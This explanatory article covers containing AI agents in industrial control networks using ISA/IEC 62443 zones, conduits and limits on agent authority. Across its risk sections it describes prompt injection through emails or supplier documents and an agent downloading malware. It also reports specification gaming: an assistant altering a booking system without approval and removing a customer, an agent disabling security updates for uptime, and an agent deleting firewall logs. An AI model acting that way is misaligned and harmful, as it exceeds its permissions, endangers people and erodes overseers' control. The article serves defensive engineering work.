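# Containing AI Agents in Industrial Control Networks with Zones and Conduits

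## Control networks, AI agents, zones and conduits

A control network is the set of computers, controllers and communication links that monitors and runs a physical process, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the ovens of a factory. Engineers also call it operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from the information technology (IT) of an office. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as systems that interact with the physical world and detect or cause a direct change in devices, processes and events. A fault in OT may lose data or money, as in an office system, but it may also overflow a tank or injure someone, so operators usually rank availability and integrity above confidentiality, and safety above all three.

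An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools with limited human direction. Containing an agent in a plant means arranging the network so that the agent does little harm if it acts wrongly. Many operators already use a suitable method from ISA/IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems. The method divides a control network into zones, which are groups of assets with the same security requirements, and connects them only through conduits, which are controlled communication channels. It predates AI agents and was designed with human intruders and ordinary software in mind.

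### One measurement up, one command down

A waterworks may dose chlorine into the water leaving a tank. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine concentration, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target concentration. If the reading is low, the PLC speeds up the dosing pump. The sensor, PLC and pump form a control loop, which runs whether or not anyone is watching it. According to NIST, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

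Engineers have long used the Purdue model to sort equipment into levels by function. The sensor and the pump belong to Level 0 and the PLC to Level 1. At Level 2, a supervisory system polls each PLC for its latest values at a fixed interval, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. In a network spread over many sites, this is usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. It displays the chlorine reading on the operator's screen (the human-machine interface, or HMI) and raises an alarm when the value leaves its permitted range. With one-minute polling, the reading on the screen can be a minute old.

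The reading then goes into the historian, the database that stores a plant's measurements over time. The historian usually counts as Level 3, the level of site-wide operations. But the levels describe functions, not locations, and in NIST's drawing of a SCADA control centre the historian shares a local network with the operators' screens. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network, with its billing, planning and email. Many operators now place a buffer network, called a demilitarized zone (DMZ), between the business network and Level 3. The original Purdue model had no such layer. Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, list it as Level 3.5 and describe it as the chokepoint that keeps an intrusion in the office from spreading into the plant. If the DMZ holds a copy of the historian's data, an analyst can study last month's chlorine figures without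 any connection to Level 3 or below.

Suppose the analyst finds that chlorine runs low on hot afternoons and wants a higher dose. The analyst's computer should not be able to send that change to the PLC. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a Level 4 device cannot communicate directly with anything at Level 2, 1 or 0. The analyst therefore asks the control room. An operator enters a new target, or setpoint, on the HMI, the supervisory system sends it to the PLC, and the PLC adjusts the pump speed over its next cycles to meet it. Control loops can also be nested, with one loop's setpoint depending on a value that another loop determines. A wrong setpoint in one loop can then also move equipment controlled by another.

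### Where plants use AI

In December 2025, CISA (the US civilian cyber security agency), the Australian Signals Directorate (Australia's signals intelligence agency) and seven partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology. The guidance includes a table of AI uses at each Purdue level, condensed below.

| Purdue level | What belongs there | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models, mainly predictive ones, and for identifying large deviations |
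| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models in some modern controllers, for detecting anomalies, balancing loads or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and other supervisory systems, operators' screens | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Forecasts of maintenance needs from historian data; recommendations to operators |
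| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT, analysis of exported plant data | Agents and large language models for business workflows; analysis of OT and IT data for anomalies and threats |

The table shows where the agencies expected each kind of AI to be used, but it mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show what plants run today. Predictive models appear at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs) and agents appear only in the bottom row, and the agencies add that these systems may work there on data exported from the plant.

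A predictive model and an LLM-based agent differ greatly in what they can output. In the guidance's fictional example, an organisation wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. A predictive model takes in sensor readings and maintenance records and returns an estimate. The estimate can be wrong, and estimates tend to get worse as the plant changes and the training data ages, which engineers call drift. But even a wrong estimate appears in a known format and a known place, and it affects the generator only if a maintenance planner acts on it.

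An LLM takes in text and generates text. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate note that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. To make an agent, developers use software to connect the model to tools, data and a memory, and to run it in a cycle. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input for the next proposal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says these systems work towards outcomes even when their objectives are loosely defined. They adapt to the results they get, and some create subtasks or further agents to do parts of the work.

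An engineer who installs the maintenance model can list every kind of output it will ever produce. Nobody can do that for the agent, but the engineer can list the agent's tools, the accounts those tools use and the machines they can reach over the network.

### The ISA/IEC 62443 family

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and ISA99, a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA), develop the standards jointly. They wrote the standards for factories and process plants, and the energy sector has since adopted them. The standards are voluntary, but contracts and national rules increasingly call for them. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues note that regulators in several EU states have begun to accept IEC 62443 as a way to show compliance with NIS2, the European directive on network security. Each part of the series covers its own subject, according to IEC's overview.

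| Part | Mainly for | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1, 1-2 | Everyone | Concepts, terms and the seven foundational requirements |
| 2-1 | Plant owners | The owner's security programme |
| 2-2 | Plant owners | Evaluating the protection of an operating system, technical and organisational measures together |
| 2-3 | Owners and suppliers | Security patches |
| 2-4 | Integrators and maintenance firms | Security capabilities of service providers |
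| 3-1 | System designers | Survey of security technologies |
| 3-2 | Owners and integrators | Risk assessment, zones and conduits, target security levels |
| 3-3 | Integrators and suppliers | Technical requirements for a whole control system |
| 4-1 | Product suppliers | Secure product development |
| 4-2 | Product suppliers | Technical requirements for individual components |

In January 2025, ISA announced a new edition of part 2-1 of the series (ISA, 2025). It followed in December with technical report 2-2, on how owners build, validate and maintain a protection scheme for a running plant (ISA, 2025). Most of the work of containing an agent falls under parts 3-2 and 3-3.

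Part 3-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) sets out the order of work. The engineer defines the system under consideration, makes an initial risk assessment, and partitions the system into zones and conduits. The engineer then compares the initial risk with what the owner will tolerate, makes a detailed assessment where the initial risk is too high, writes a specification, and gets the owner's approval.

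The IEC defines a zone as a "grouping of logical or physical assets based upon risk or other criteria". The other criteria include the assets' criticality, function and location, who needs access to them and which organisation is responsible for them. A conduit is a "logical grouping of communication channels that share common security requirements" and connects two or more zones. Engineers also use the term for a controlled link between a zone and an outside network, such as a vendor's cloud. Every asset in the system must belong to either a zone or a conduit, so no device, such as an old modem, can be left undocumented. The strictest controls go at the boundaries, so that an intruder who has taken over a poorly protected zone cannot move freely into a better protected one.

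Zones need not follow the Purdue levels. Two PLCs at Level 1 may belong to different zones because one doses chlorine and the other opens the car park gate. This freedom has become more useful as more systems depart from the Purdue hierarchy. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues give the example of aggregators, companies that coordinate thousands of small solar plants and batteries over the internet. Their communication paths cross several Purdue levels and bypass the traditional boundary of the control network. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues regard the Purdue model as a baseline and the risk-based method of part 3-2 as the more flexible approach. An agent that runs on a vendor's servers, reads plant data and proposes setpoints has no natural Purdue level either, but it can still be assigned to a zone.

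The seven foundational requirements are the headings under which the standards group everything they ask of a system. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), which is part 3-3, breaks each of them down into specific system requirements:

1. *Identification and authentication control*: the system establishes who or what is asking for access. Software processes and devices have a requirement of their own, separate from the one for human users, and an agent comes under it.
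2. *Use control*: an identified user can do only what its permissions allow, and the system records what it did.
3. *System integrity*: nobody can alter software, messages or stored information without authorisation. Checks on inputs and predictable outputs also come under this heading.
4. *Data confidentiality*: information stays out of the hands of those without a right to it.
5. *Restricted data flow*: data moves between parts of the network only along permitted paths. Zones and conduits are the means.
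6. *Timely response to events*: logs and continuous monitoring let staff notice a violation and act on it.
7. *Resource availability*: the control system keeps working under overload or attack, and staff can restore it from backups.

Part 3-3 also ties its requirements to security levels from 1 to 4, with higher levels protecting against adversaries with more skill and resources. These are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels, which are also numbered 1 to 4 but belong to functional safety. That discipline covers safety instrumented systems, which use separate sensors, logic and actuators to bring a process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. Safety integrity levels have their own standards, which for the process industries are the IEC 61511 series (IEC, 2026).

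A safety integrity level indicates how reliably a protective function works when needed. At level 2, a function that acts only on demand must fail on fewer than one in a hundred demands. The IEC defines a security level as a "measure of confidence" that a system, zone or conduit has no vulnerabilities and functions as intended. A rating on one scale cannot be converted to the other. For example, a shutdown system may be extremely reliable against worn valves and broken wires but still be insecure because the whole shift knows its password.

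### Error, misalignment, compromise

Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists five categories of risk from the agencies' 2026 publication on AI agents: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. For containment, a coarser division into three causes of harmful action is enough.

An agent can fail through error, when it pursues the task its operators gave it but gets something wrong. It may misread a unit, work from an outdated drawing, or hallucinate, generating a plausible but false statement or value. This can happen without an adversary or a strange motive, and all other software in a plant is prone to some form of error too.

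Another is misalignment, in which the agent pursues something other than what its operators intended. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report that an AI assistant, asked to reserve gym classes, had altered a booking system without approval to book beyond the permitted period. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The directorate classified the incident as specification gaming, where an agent finds a shortcut that meets the stated objective but conflicts with what the user wanted. One press report cannot show how often agents behave this way, but an agent in a plant could follow the same pattern, using working access to pursue a legitimate goal and harming someone the instruction did not mention. Misalignment can also be harder to see. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) named "unintended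 or deceptive behaviour" among the problems that autonomy and tool access can create.

The remaining route is compromise, in which an outsider gains influence over the agent, its inputs, its tools or its credentials. Stolen passwords and tampered software threaten an agent as they do any program. Prompt injection, in which an agent treats text placed in its inputs as instructions, is specific to systems built on language models. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email containing a malicious prompt that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In a plant, the text could arrive in a supplier's manual, a maintenance ticket or the free-text field of an alarm, all of which a useful agent would have reason to read.

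Software engineers have dealt with a similar attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre rejects the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and does not inherently distinguish between them. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark which passages are data, or try to detect attacks, but each of these methods adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

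The centre prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a high-privilege component that someone with low privileges can trick into acting for them. The Record, reporting on the same post, quotes its conclusion that prompt injection will remain a "residual risk" which organisations have to manage through design, construction and operation. A plant designer who follows this advice would not rely on any model to resist every attack, though better models may well resist more of them.

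An engineer can include all three routes in the risk assessment of part 3-2, even though IEC defines cyber security as measures against unauthorised access or attack. The first two routes may not fit that definition, because an agent that errs or games its instructions may be using access that its owner granted. But the same document's definition of a threat is wider and includes any circumstance or event that could harm operations. A note to it mentions individuals who unintentionally destroy or modify control logic, but the definition itself is not limited to individuals.

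### Limiting what the agent can reach

At the waterworks, an agent might send the chlorine PLC a setpoint of 8 milligrams per litre instead of the correct 0.8. It could have misplaced a decimal point, followed instructions to eliminate low-chlorine alarms, which a tenfold dose would do, or followed an instruction hidden in a supplier's data sheet. In each case, the PLC receives the same message and the pump responds in the same way.

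In December 2016, the Industroyer malware caused a power outage in Kyiv by sending syntactically legitimate commands. According to Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues, monitoring tools without knowledge of the protocol could not distinguish these commands from authorised actions. Power grid field equipment of this kind acts on a valid command, and the message does not include the sender's reasons for sending it.

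Segmentation, the division of a network into zones and conduits, limits what an agent can reach, whatever its reasons for acting, by controlling the path its messages take. If the agent's zone has no conduit to the PLC, the setpoint of 8 never arrives. If there is a conduit and it forwards only values between 0.5 and 1.0, the worst the agent can do by that path is hold the dose at one end of the range. These limits hold even if nobody has correctly diagnosed the agent's motives, its developers aligned it badly, or nobody recognised the data sheet as an attack. An engineer can check them by inspecting firewalls and wiring, which is much easier than checking what a language model will do next.

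However, NIST warns that boundary devices between zones do nothing about movement inside a zone, so an agent that shares a zone with an engineering workstation may be able to reach everything the workstation can. An agent can also act through people. NIST lists inaccurate information sent to operators among the incidents a plant should expect, because it can lead them to take harmful actions. Even an agent with no connection to any controller can recommend a setpoint of 8 to an operator, who can enter it on the HMI.

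## Deciding what an AI agent may do in a plant

Before drawing any zones, the engineer has to decide what changes the agent will be able to cause in the plant. An agent that only studies last month's chlorine figures needs data to flow out of the control network and nothing to flow back. An agent that sets the chlorine dose needs a way in, which the engineer then has to protect for as long as it exists. Designers and operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, as the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advise in their May 2026 guidance on AI agents.

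### A ladder of authority

The choices form a ladder with four rungs:

1. *Advising*: the agent reads plant data and gives people forecasts or explanations.
2. *Proposing*: the agent recommends a specific change, and an operator enters it.
3. *Writing setpoints*: the agent sends new values to the controllers itself, within limits it cannot alter.
4. *Changing logic*: the agent alters the programs that the controllers run.

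In 2025, TotalEnergies was piloting an AI assistant that advises operators at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Its maker, Honeywell (2025), reported that the assistant had forecast five potential events on one processing unit, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. Operators could use that time to correct the process. Five forecasts are too few to show how reliable the assistant is, and Honeywell gave no count of missed events or false warnings.

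The worst credible result of letting an agent give advice is that people believe wrong advice. If an agent reports healthy chlorine levels while the real level falls, a town may drink poorly disinfected water. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss problems the AI misses, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. They suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The argument for allowing advice is that the existing sensors and alarms stay in place, so a plant that ignores the agent is no worse off than before. But even read access carries some risk, because an advising agent may need to read network and logic diagrams, which the same agencies count among the data most valuable to an adversary.

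ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, spent six months on the second rung with an AI model for a distillation column. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators reviewed the model's recommended settings and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), which supervises and controls a continuous plant. The engineers could watch how the model behaved on the real process while a person checked each recommendation before it could affect the valves.

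An operator may approve a bad proposal from an agent, so the worst credible consequence of a proposal is the same as that of a direct command. At ENEOS Materials, operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 times a day. Someone who reviews proposals at that rate, almost all of them good, may stop checking them. For slower decisions, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate suggest putting AI recommendations through the plant's existing change management process, where a second person would normally review them.

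A Korean research institute has tested the third rung in drinking water treatment. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* describes a system in which seven AI models make hourly predictions of the best dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together. Software tries each dose in a digital twin, a simulation of the waterworks, before the real plant uses the result. In a 12-week test, the system used 6.88% less chemical on average than previous methods, and the treated water stayed clear. An automatic system can adjust the dose as the raw water changes, without waiting for an operator.

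An agent on this rung can, at worst, hold every value it controls at the most harmful point of its permitted range until somebody intervenes. Separate limits on each value may not be enough. A chlorine pump speed that gives the right concentration at full water flow gives several times that concentration at low flow, even if the speed and the flow each stay within their permitted ranges. The engineer also has to set limits on combinations of values.

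For the fourth rung, companies already use AI to write control programs, though writing a program is not the same as running it in a plant. Siemens reports that more than 100 companies in 19 countries have piloted its Eigen Engineering Agent, which speeds up PLC programming, device configuration and the design of operator screens. Two benchmarks from October 2026 show why such programs need testing. One of them, *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), compared programs written by eight LLMs with reference programs after every scan, the cycle in which a PLC reads its inputs, runs its logic and updates its outputs. The share of programs that compiled (that is, that the software tools accepted as valid code) was 11.92 percentage points higher than the share that ran correctly. The faults included arithmetic and timing errors, and checking the outputs only at every fifth scan missed about 22%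 of a sample of 157 failures.

*PLCWorld* (2026) tests LLM-written programs in simulated plants on 100 motion-control and material-handling tasks. It scores task success and safety violations separately because a conveyor program can deliver every box and still move a gripper at the wrong moment.

The worst credible consequence is broader here than on the other rungs. The rule that keeps the chlorine setpoint between 0.5 and 1.0 milligrams per litre may be a few lines of PLC code, and an agent that can change the code can remove the rule. A fault can also stay hidden for months until a rare condition triggers it. But engineers can test a program on a simulator before any controller runs it, so an owner can let the agent write programs and allow only people to load them.

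### The official advice

In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate conclude that LLMs and similar systems "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a control network, because LLMs can hallucinate and AI may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions independently. They define safety as functional safety, so the conclusion applies to decisions such as whether to shut down an overheating boiler, but not to an LLM suggesting a cheaper pumping schedule.

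In the second statement, which covers control in general, the agencies advise owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. This is weaker than a ban, since the agencies accept that some AI will influence control directly. They ask for caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They even consider AI that updates control logic, for which they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state that bring in a person.

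The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter. It says organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Taken literally, this keeps an agent away from the chlorine setpoint. But the guidance is mainly about bringing LLM-based agents into IT environments, and it refers readers back to the December document for the governance of AI in OT.

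One of their reasons is specification gaming. Their hypothetical example is an agent told to maximise system uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. Plant owners value uptime, so it would be a natural goal to give an agent. The harm from such a shortcut depends on the agent's authority. An agent that only advises can recommend postponing the updates, and a competent administrator will ask why, but an agent with administrator rights can switch them off itself. Uptime will then improve until an intruder exploits one of the unpatched faults.

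The agencies recommend that developers include security constraints alongside performance goals and test for gaming before deployment. They also recommend graduated autonomy, in which an organisation starts the agent with narrow permissions, evaluates it continuously, and widens or withdraws its authority based on the results. The agent should not be able to change its own privileges.

### Learning controllers already running plants

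Several companies have given AI direct control of industrial processes, and some of these systems have been running for years. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns which actions bring the highest total reward.

The best-documented case is the distillation column at ENEOS Materials, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and conventional controllers had not achieved both. Engineers trained the AI on a simulator built from plant data, and trained it further when they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. The AI then proposed valve settings for six months before the company let it set the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still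 active.

The first continuous run lasted 35 days in January and February 2022. Control Global, in coverage sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, reports that the run needed no manual takeover and produced nothing outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the controller had been formally adopted after a field test of almost a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The AI used 40% less steam than manual control had needed to maintain the liquid level. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and the company had traced no problems to the model.

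Other deployments are larger:

| Site | What the AI controls | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ENEOS refinery, Kawasaki, Japan | 13 valves of a crude oil distillation unit with 930 sensors, from January 2024 | More stable and efficient than manual operation |
| Aramco gas plant, Fadhili, Saudi Arabia | Removal of acid gas, by several coordinated learning agents | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |
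| State Grid distribution network, Xinchang, China | Hydropower units and power lines, in a pilot | About 32% more local use of renewable energy than a year earlier |

ENEOS developed the refinery system with the AI company Preferred Networks. *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (ENEOS, 2024) lists that system and a similar one on a butadiene unit as in regular operation. At Fadhili, Yokogawa (2025) trained the agents on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. The company described the savings as initial results, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

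The agent in the Chinese pilot does more than adjust values. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that when solar output surged on 12 June, the agent issued commands to halt hydropower units and changed the operating mode of five lines, which stopped power from flowing backwards through the network. The 32% year-on-year rise is hard to attribute to the agent because it also includes the effects of new solar panels and different weather.

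These results make a good case for the third rung on suitable processes, but they don't show that it is safe everywhere. ENEOS Materials chose a task that conventional control had not solved, and its manager Yoshiro Sakura said the company did not want to replace ordinary controllers that already worked well. A waterworks whose existing loop holds the chlorine level steady would gain much less. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate also tell owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job.

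Savings are also weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a controller causes problems at random, averaging 0.75 a year. The chance of four years without a problem is e⁻³, or about 5%. So four trouble-free years on one column make a higher rate unlikely, but they aren't enough to distinguish a controller that fails once a decade from one that fails once a century. Sakura's own rule was that the AI was "never the only safety barrier".

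The agencies' warnings and the plants' results also concern mostly different kinds of software. A learning controller of this kind reads a fixed set of sensors and adjusts a fixed set of valves. It reads no emails or manuals, so it isn't exposed to prompt injection. It can still earn a high reward in unintended ways. A reward that counted only saved steam, for example, would favour saving steam at the expense of the product. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, called the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. But a badly designed reward can affect the plant only through the few valves the controller adjusts, whereas an LLM agent may have a dozen tools. Four years of success with a learning controller is therefore weak evidence for giving an LLM agent the same authority. An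 owner could reasonably let a learning controller write setpoints for one column and allow an LLM agent at the same site only to propose changes.

### An agent that can restart a live process

Some agents defend the control network instead of running the process, and their authority is harder to place on the ladder. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained one to respond to intruders. They built a software replica of a small plant, with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two simulated water tanks. Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of network packets. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the component, changes its credentials and network address, and can briefly interrupt operations.

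The agent never sees the intruder directly. The best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them with each new set of counts. If the intruder controls the first tank in 150 of the guesses, the agent treats the probability as 30%. In training, it learned to minimise a total penalty, with 10 points for each interval a tank is corrupted, 2 for resetting a computer and 3 for resetting a tank process. If the agent looked only one interval ahead, resetting the tank would be worthwhile at any probability above 30%, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. Looking further ahead can justify an earlier reset, since a tank stays corrupted until someone resets it.

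Le and Stadler tested the trained agents in the replica against three simulated attackers. One attacked as quickly as possible, one explored first, and one changed its path in response to resets. Against all three, the best agent performed nearly as well as an ideal agent that could see everything. It did somewhat worse in the replica than in the simpler simulation used for training.

The argument for giving an agent this power is speed. It can act within the same 30 seconds in which the suspicious traffic appears, while an on-call engineer may need an hour to reach the plant. However, the researchers set the penalty for restarting a tank at 3 points, whatever the tank is doing. In a real plant, how much a restart disrupts operations depends on when it happens. Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety, and they plan to include it in tests on an industrial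 testbed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, also points out that the best agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves, and a real intruder may behave differently.

The agent can stop a process even though it writes no setpoints and changes no control logic, so any list of an agent's powers should include commands such as restart, open, close and disconnect as a separate category. The Australian Signals Directorate lists system resets among the actions that should require a person's approval, and recommends classifying each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Using that classification, the plant's owner might let the agent reset an operator's screen when a second screen is available, but require a call to the control room before it restarts a tank.

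### Listing what the agent could write to

The first step in part 3-2 of ISA/IEC 62443 is to define the system under consideration. The owner marks its perimeter and identifies every access point, usually using an inventory, network diagrams and data flow diagrams. An agent adds items that older diagrams lack: the computer that runs the model, the software that carries out the agent's steps, its memory, its tools and the accounts those tools use. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the link to them is also an access point.

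The engineer then lists everything the agent could write to, directly or through its tools. Permissions matter here more than the task description. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. It deletes the logs, because its permissions allow this. For an invented agent at the waterworks, part of the list might look like this:

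| Access | Intended use | What the agent could also change |
|---|---|---|
| Historian account | Read chlorine measurements | Stored measurements, if the account allows writing |
| Setpoint tool | Adjust the chlorine dose | Any other setpoint the tool's account can reach |
| Maintenance tickets | Report a worn pump | What technicians repair, replace or switch off |
| Shared folder | Save weekly reports | Files that an engineer later loads into a PLC |
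| Messages to the control room | Explain recommendations | Operators' decisions |

Only the second row looks like control of the plant, but the fourth can put the agent on the highest rung of the ladder, even if the agent's owner believes it only writes reports. If the agent can pass tasks to other agents, the list should include those agents' permissions too.

### Assessing the worst combination

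The team next does an initial risk assessment to find the greatest risk that a compromise of the system could create, before counting safeguards. It considers harm to people and the environment, lost production, poor product quality, costs, legal trouble and damage to reputation. If the process is hazardous, the team should take the worst physical outcomes from the existing process hazard analysis, in which engineers have already identified what can burst, catch fire or poison someone.

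For the waterworks, the team therefore ignores the permitted range of 0.5 to 1.0 milligrams per litre for now and takes the worst dose to be the most the pump can physically deliver. The team also has to consider the rows of the table in combination. An overdose alone would probably trigger an alarm, and an operator would stop the pump. An overdose combined with false readings, or with a ticket that sends the backup sensor away for repair, could last much longer. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. It recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that covers interactions between people, software and equipment as well as failures of single parts.

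A risk matrix normally combines impact with likelihood, but there are few data on how often an LLM agent in a plant will err, game its goal or be compromised by an attacker. For this first assessment, a cautious team can assume that the harmful combination will occur and rate the risk by impact alone. It can do this even for an agent that has behaved well in every trial, because this step is meant to show what the safeguards have to prevent. If the team counts the safeguards from the start, it can't tell which of them it depends on.

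If the result exceeds the risk the owner will tolerate, part 3-2 requires a detailed assessment. The owner can often reduce the risk before then by taking authority away from the agent. Making the historian account read-only removes one row from the worst combination, and moving the weekly reports to a folder that no engineering computer uses removes another. The agent can still do its task after both changes. The team should repeat the exercise whenever the agent gains a tool, because a tool that is harmless by itself can complete a dangerous combination.

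## Dividing the network into zones around the agent

Once the team knows the worst an agent could do, the engineer can decide which machines may share a zone with it. Part 3-2 puts this step before the detailed risk assessment, so the first division is provisional. If the detailed assessment shows that a zone holds too much, the engineer splits it and assesses each new zone.

### The six partitioning rules

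The third group of zone and conduit requirements (ZCRs) in part 3-2 contains six rules, numbered ZCR 3.1 to 3.6. Each has consequences for AI agents, although none was written for them.

1. *Group assets by risk or other criteria (ZCR 3.1).* The team compares the agent with its possible neighbours. At the waterworks, a vendor may update the model, the agent may read documents from outside the company, and its behaviour may change with its instructions. None of this is true of the historian or the operators' screens, so the agent has different security requirements from both.
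2. *Separate business assets from control system assets (ZCR 3.2).* A useful agent often needs data from both sides, such as maintenance tickets from the office and chlorine readings from the plant. If one computer connects directly to both networks, it becomes a bridge between them. The engineer should put the agent on one side and give it copies of the data from the other.
3. *Separate safety-related assets (ZCR 3.3).* If the owner can't separate them, the whole zone counts as safety-related. An agent that shares a zone with a shutdown controller would therefore have to meet the requirements of a safety zone.
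4. *Separate devices that connect temporarily (ZCR 3.4).* The usual examples are maintenance laptops and USB devices. A technician's laptop may now also run an agent that writes PLC programs. It can pick up a malicious instruction from the internet in the evening and connect to a PLC the next morning.
5. *Separate wireless devices from wired ones (ZCR 3.5).* Walls don't stop radio signals, so more people can reach a wireless device. An agent on an operator's tablet belongs in a wireless zone, and the access point acts as a conduit to the wired network.
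6. *Separate devices that connect through external networks (ZCR 3.6).* This rule covers suppliers' remote access, and it also covers an agent on a vendor's servers. The link to those servers needs its own security requirements, even if the vendor already has an approved link for maintenance.

The rules in Part 3-2 on temporary, wireless and external connections are recommendations, so owners have some freedom in applying them. One agent can also fall under several of these rules. For example, an assistant on a tablet that sends its questions to a cloud model is temporary, wireless and externally connected. In that case, it helps to consider each part of the agent separately.

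### Where each part of the agent belongs

In December 2025, IEC published a specification on applying the 62443 series to the Industrial Internet of Things, meaning industrial equipment with pervasive network connections. According to the specification, functions that used to run in one device may now be spread over many components, including cloud services. Engineers then have to assign functions, as well as devices, to zones. An agent is a good example because its parts need very different access.

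| Part | Function | Suitable place |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | Receives text and returns a proposed step | A zone with no path to plant equipment, reachable only from the planning software |
| Planning software | Runs the cycle of proposals, actions and results | The agent's own zone |
| Memory | Stores notes and earlier results | The agent's own zone, with a separate store for each agent |
| Reading tools | Fetch measurements and documents | The agent's own zone, reading from copies |
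| Writing tools | Turn an approved request into a command | The conduit, on a computer the agent can't log in to |
| Credentials | Give the tools access to other systems | A vault outside the agent's zone |

The model server is the easiest part to place. It needs a lot of computing power, but it doesn't need access to the plant because it only returns text to the planning software. A compromised model server can still send the planning software a harmful step, but it can't carry out that step.

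The tools that write to the control system, and their credentials, need the most care. If the chlorine setpoint tool runs on the same computer as the planning software, and the agent can read files there, the agent might find the tool's password and log in to the supervisory system directly. Its commands would then bypass a check that accepts only values between 0.5 and 1.0 milligrams per litre. If the tool runs on a separate computer inside the conduit, the agent can only send it a request.

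CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, recommends vaults that store and regularly replace privileged credentials. It also recommends just-in-time access, in which an account receives a privilege only when needed and for a limited period. The guide describes both for human and vendor access, but they also suit an agent's tools. A person or a fixed rule has to approve the access, because a vault that grants it whenever the agent asks won't stop an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal.

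The same guide describes read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. With these, the setpoint tool's account could read the outlet measurement and write the chlorine setpoint, but not read or write any other value. Many older controllers don't support permissions for individual data points. CISA advises owners of such equipment to add compensating controls around it, and for an agent the natural place for those controls is the conduit.

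If an agent reads a malicious instruction in a supplier's manual and saves it to memory, the instruction remains there after someone deletes the manual. Staff therefore need to be able to inspect and erase the agent's memory, which is easy to overlook because it looks like harmless text. Records of the agent's actions should leave the zone as the software creates them, so that the agent can't alter them later. CISA similarly advises plants to push logs of privileged sessions out of the control network, with no return path.

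### Why the agent needs its own zone

A conduit's controls apply only between zones. Two computers in the same zone may be connected by a channel that belongs to no conduit. ISA (2020) defines a channel as a "specific logical or physical communication link between assets".

If the planning software shares a zone with nine other computers, it may have a direct path to each of them that no boundary device checks. Giving the software its own zone removes those paths. It also lets staff disconnect the software without cutting off anything else, which matters if they have to make that decision in the middle of the night.

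The agent also combines two properties that plants usually keep apart. It reads text written by outsiders, as an office computer does, and it may have working access to the process, as an operator's workstation does. Placing it in a zone with office computers would put a system with access to the plant alongside all of them, while placing it with operators' screens would put a system that outsiders can influence alongside those screens.

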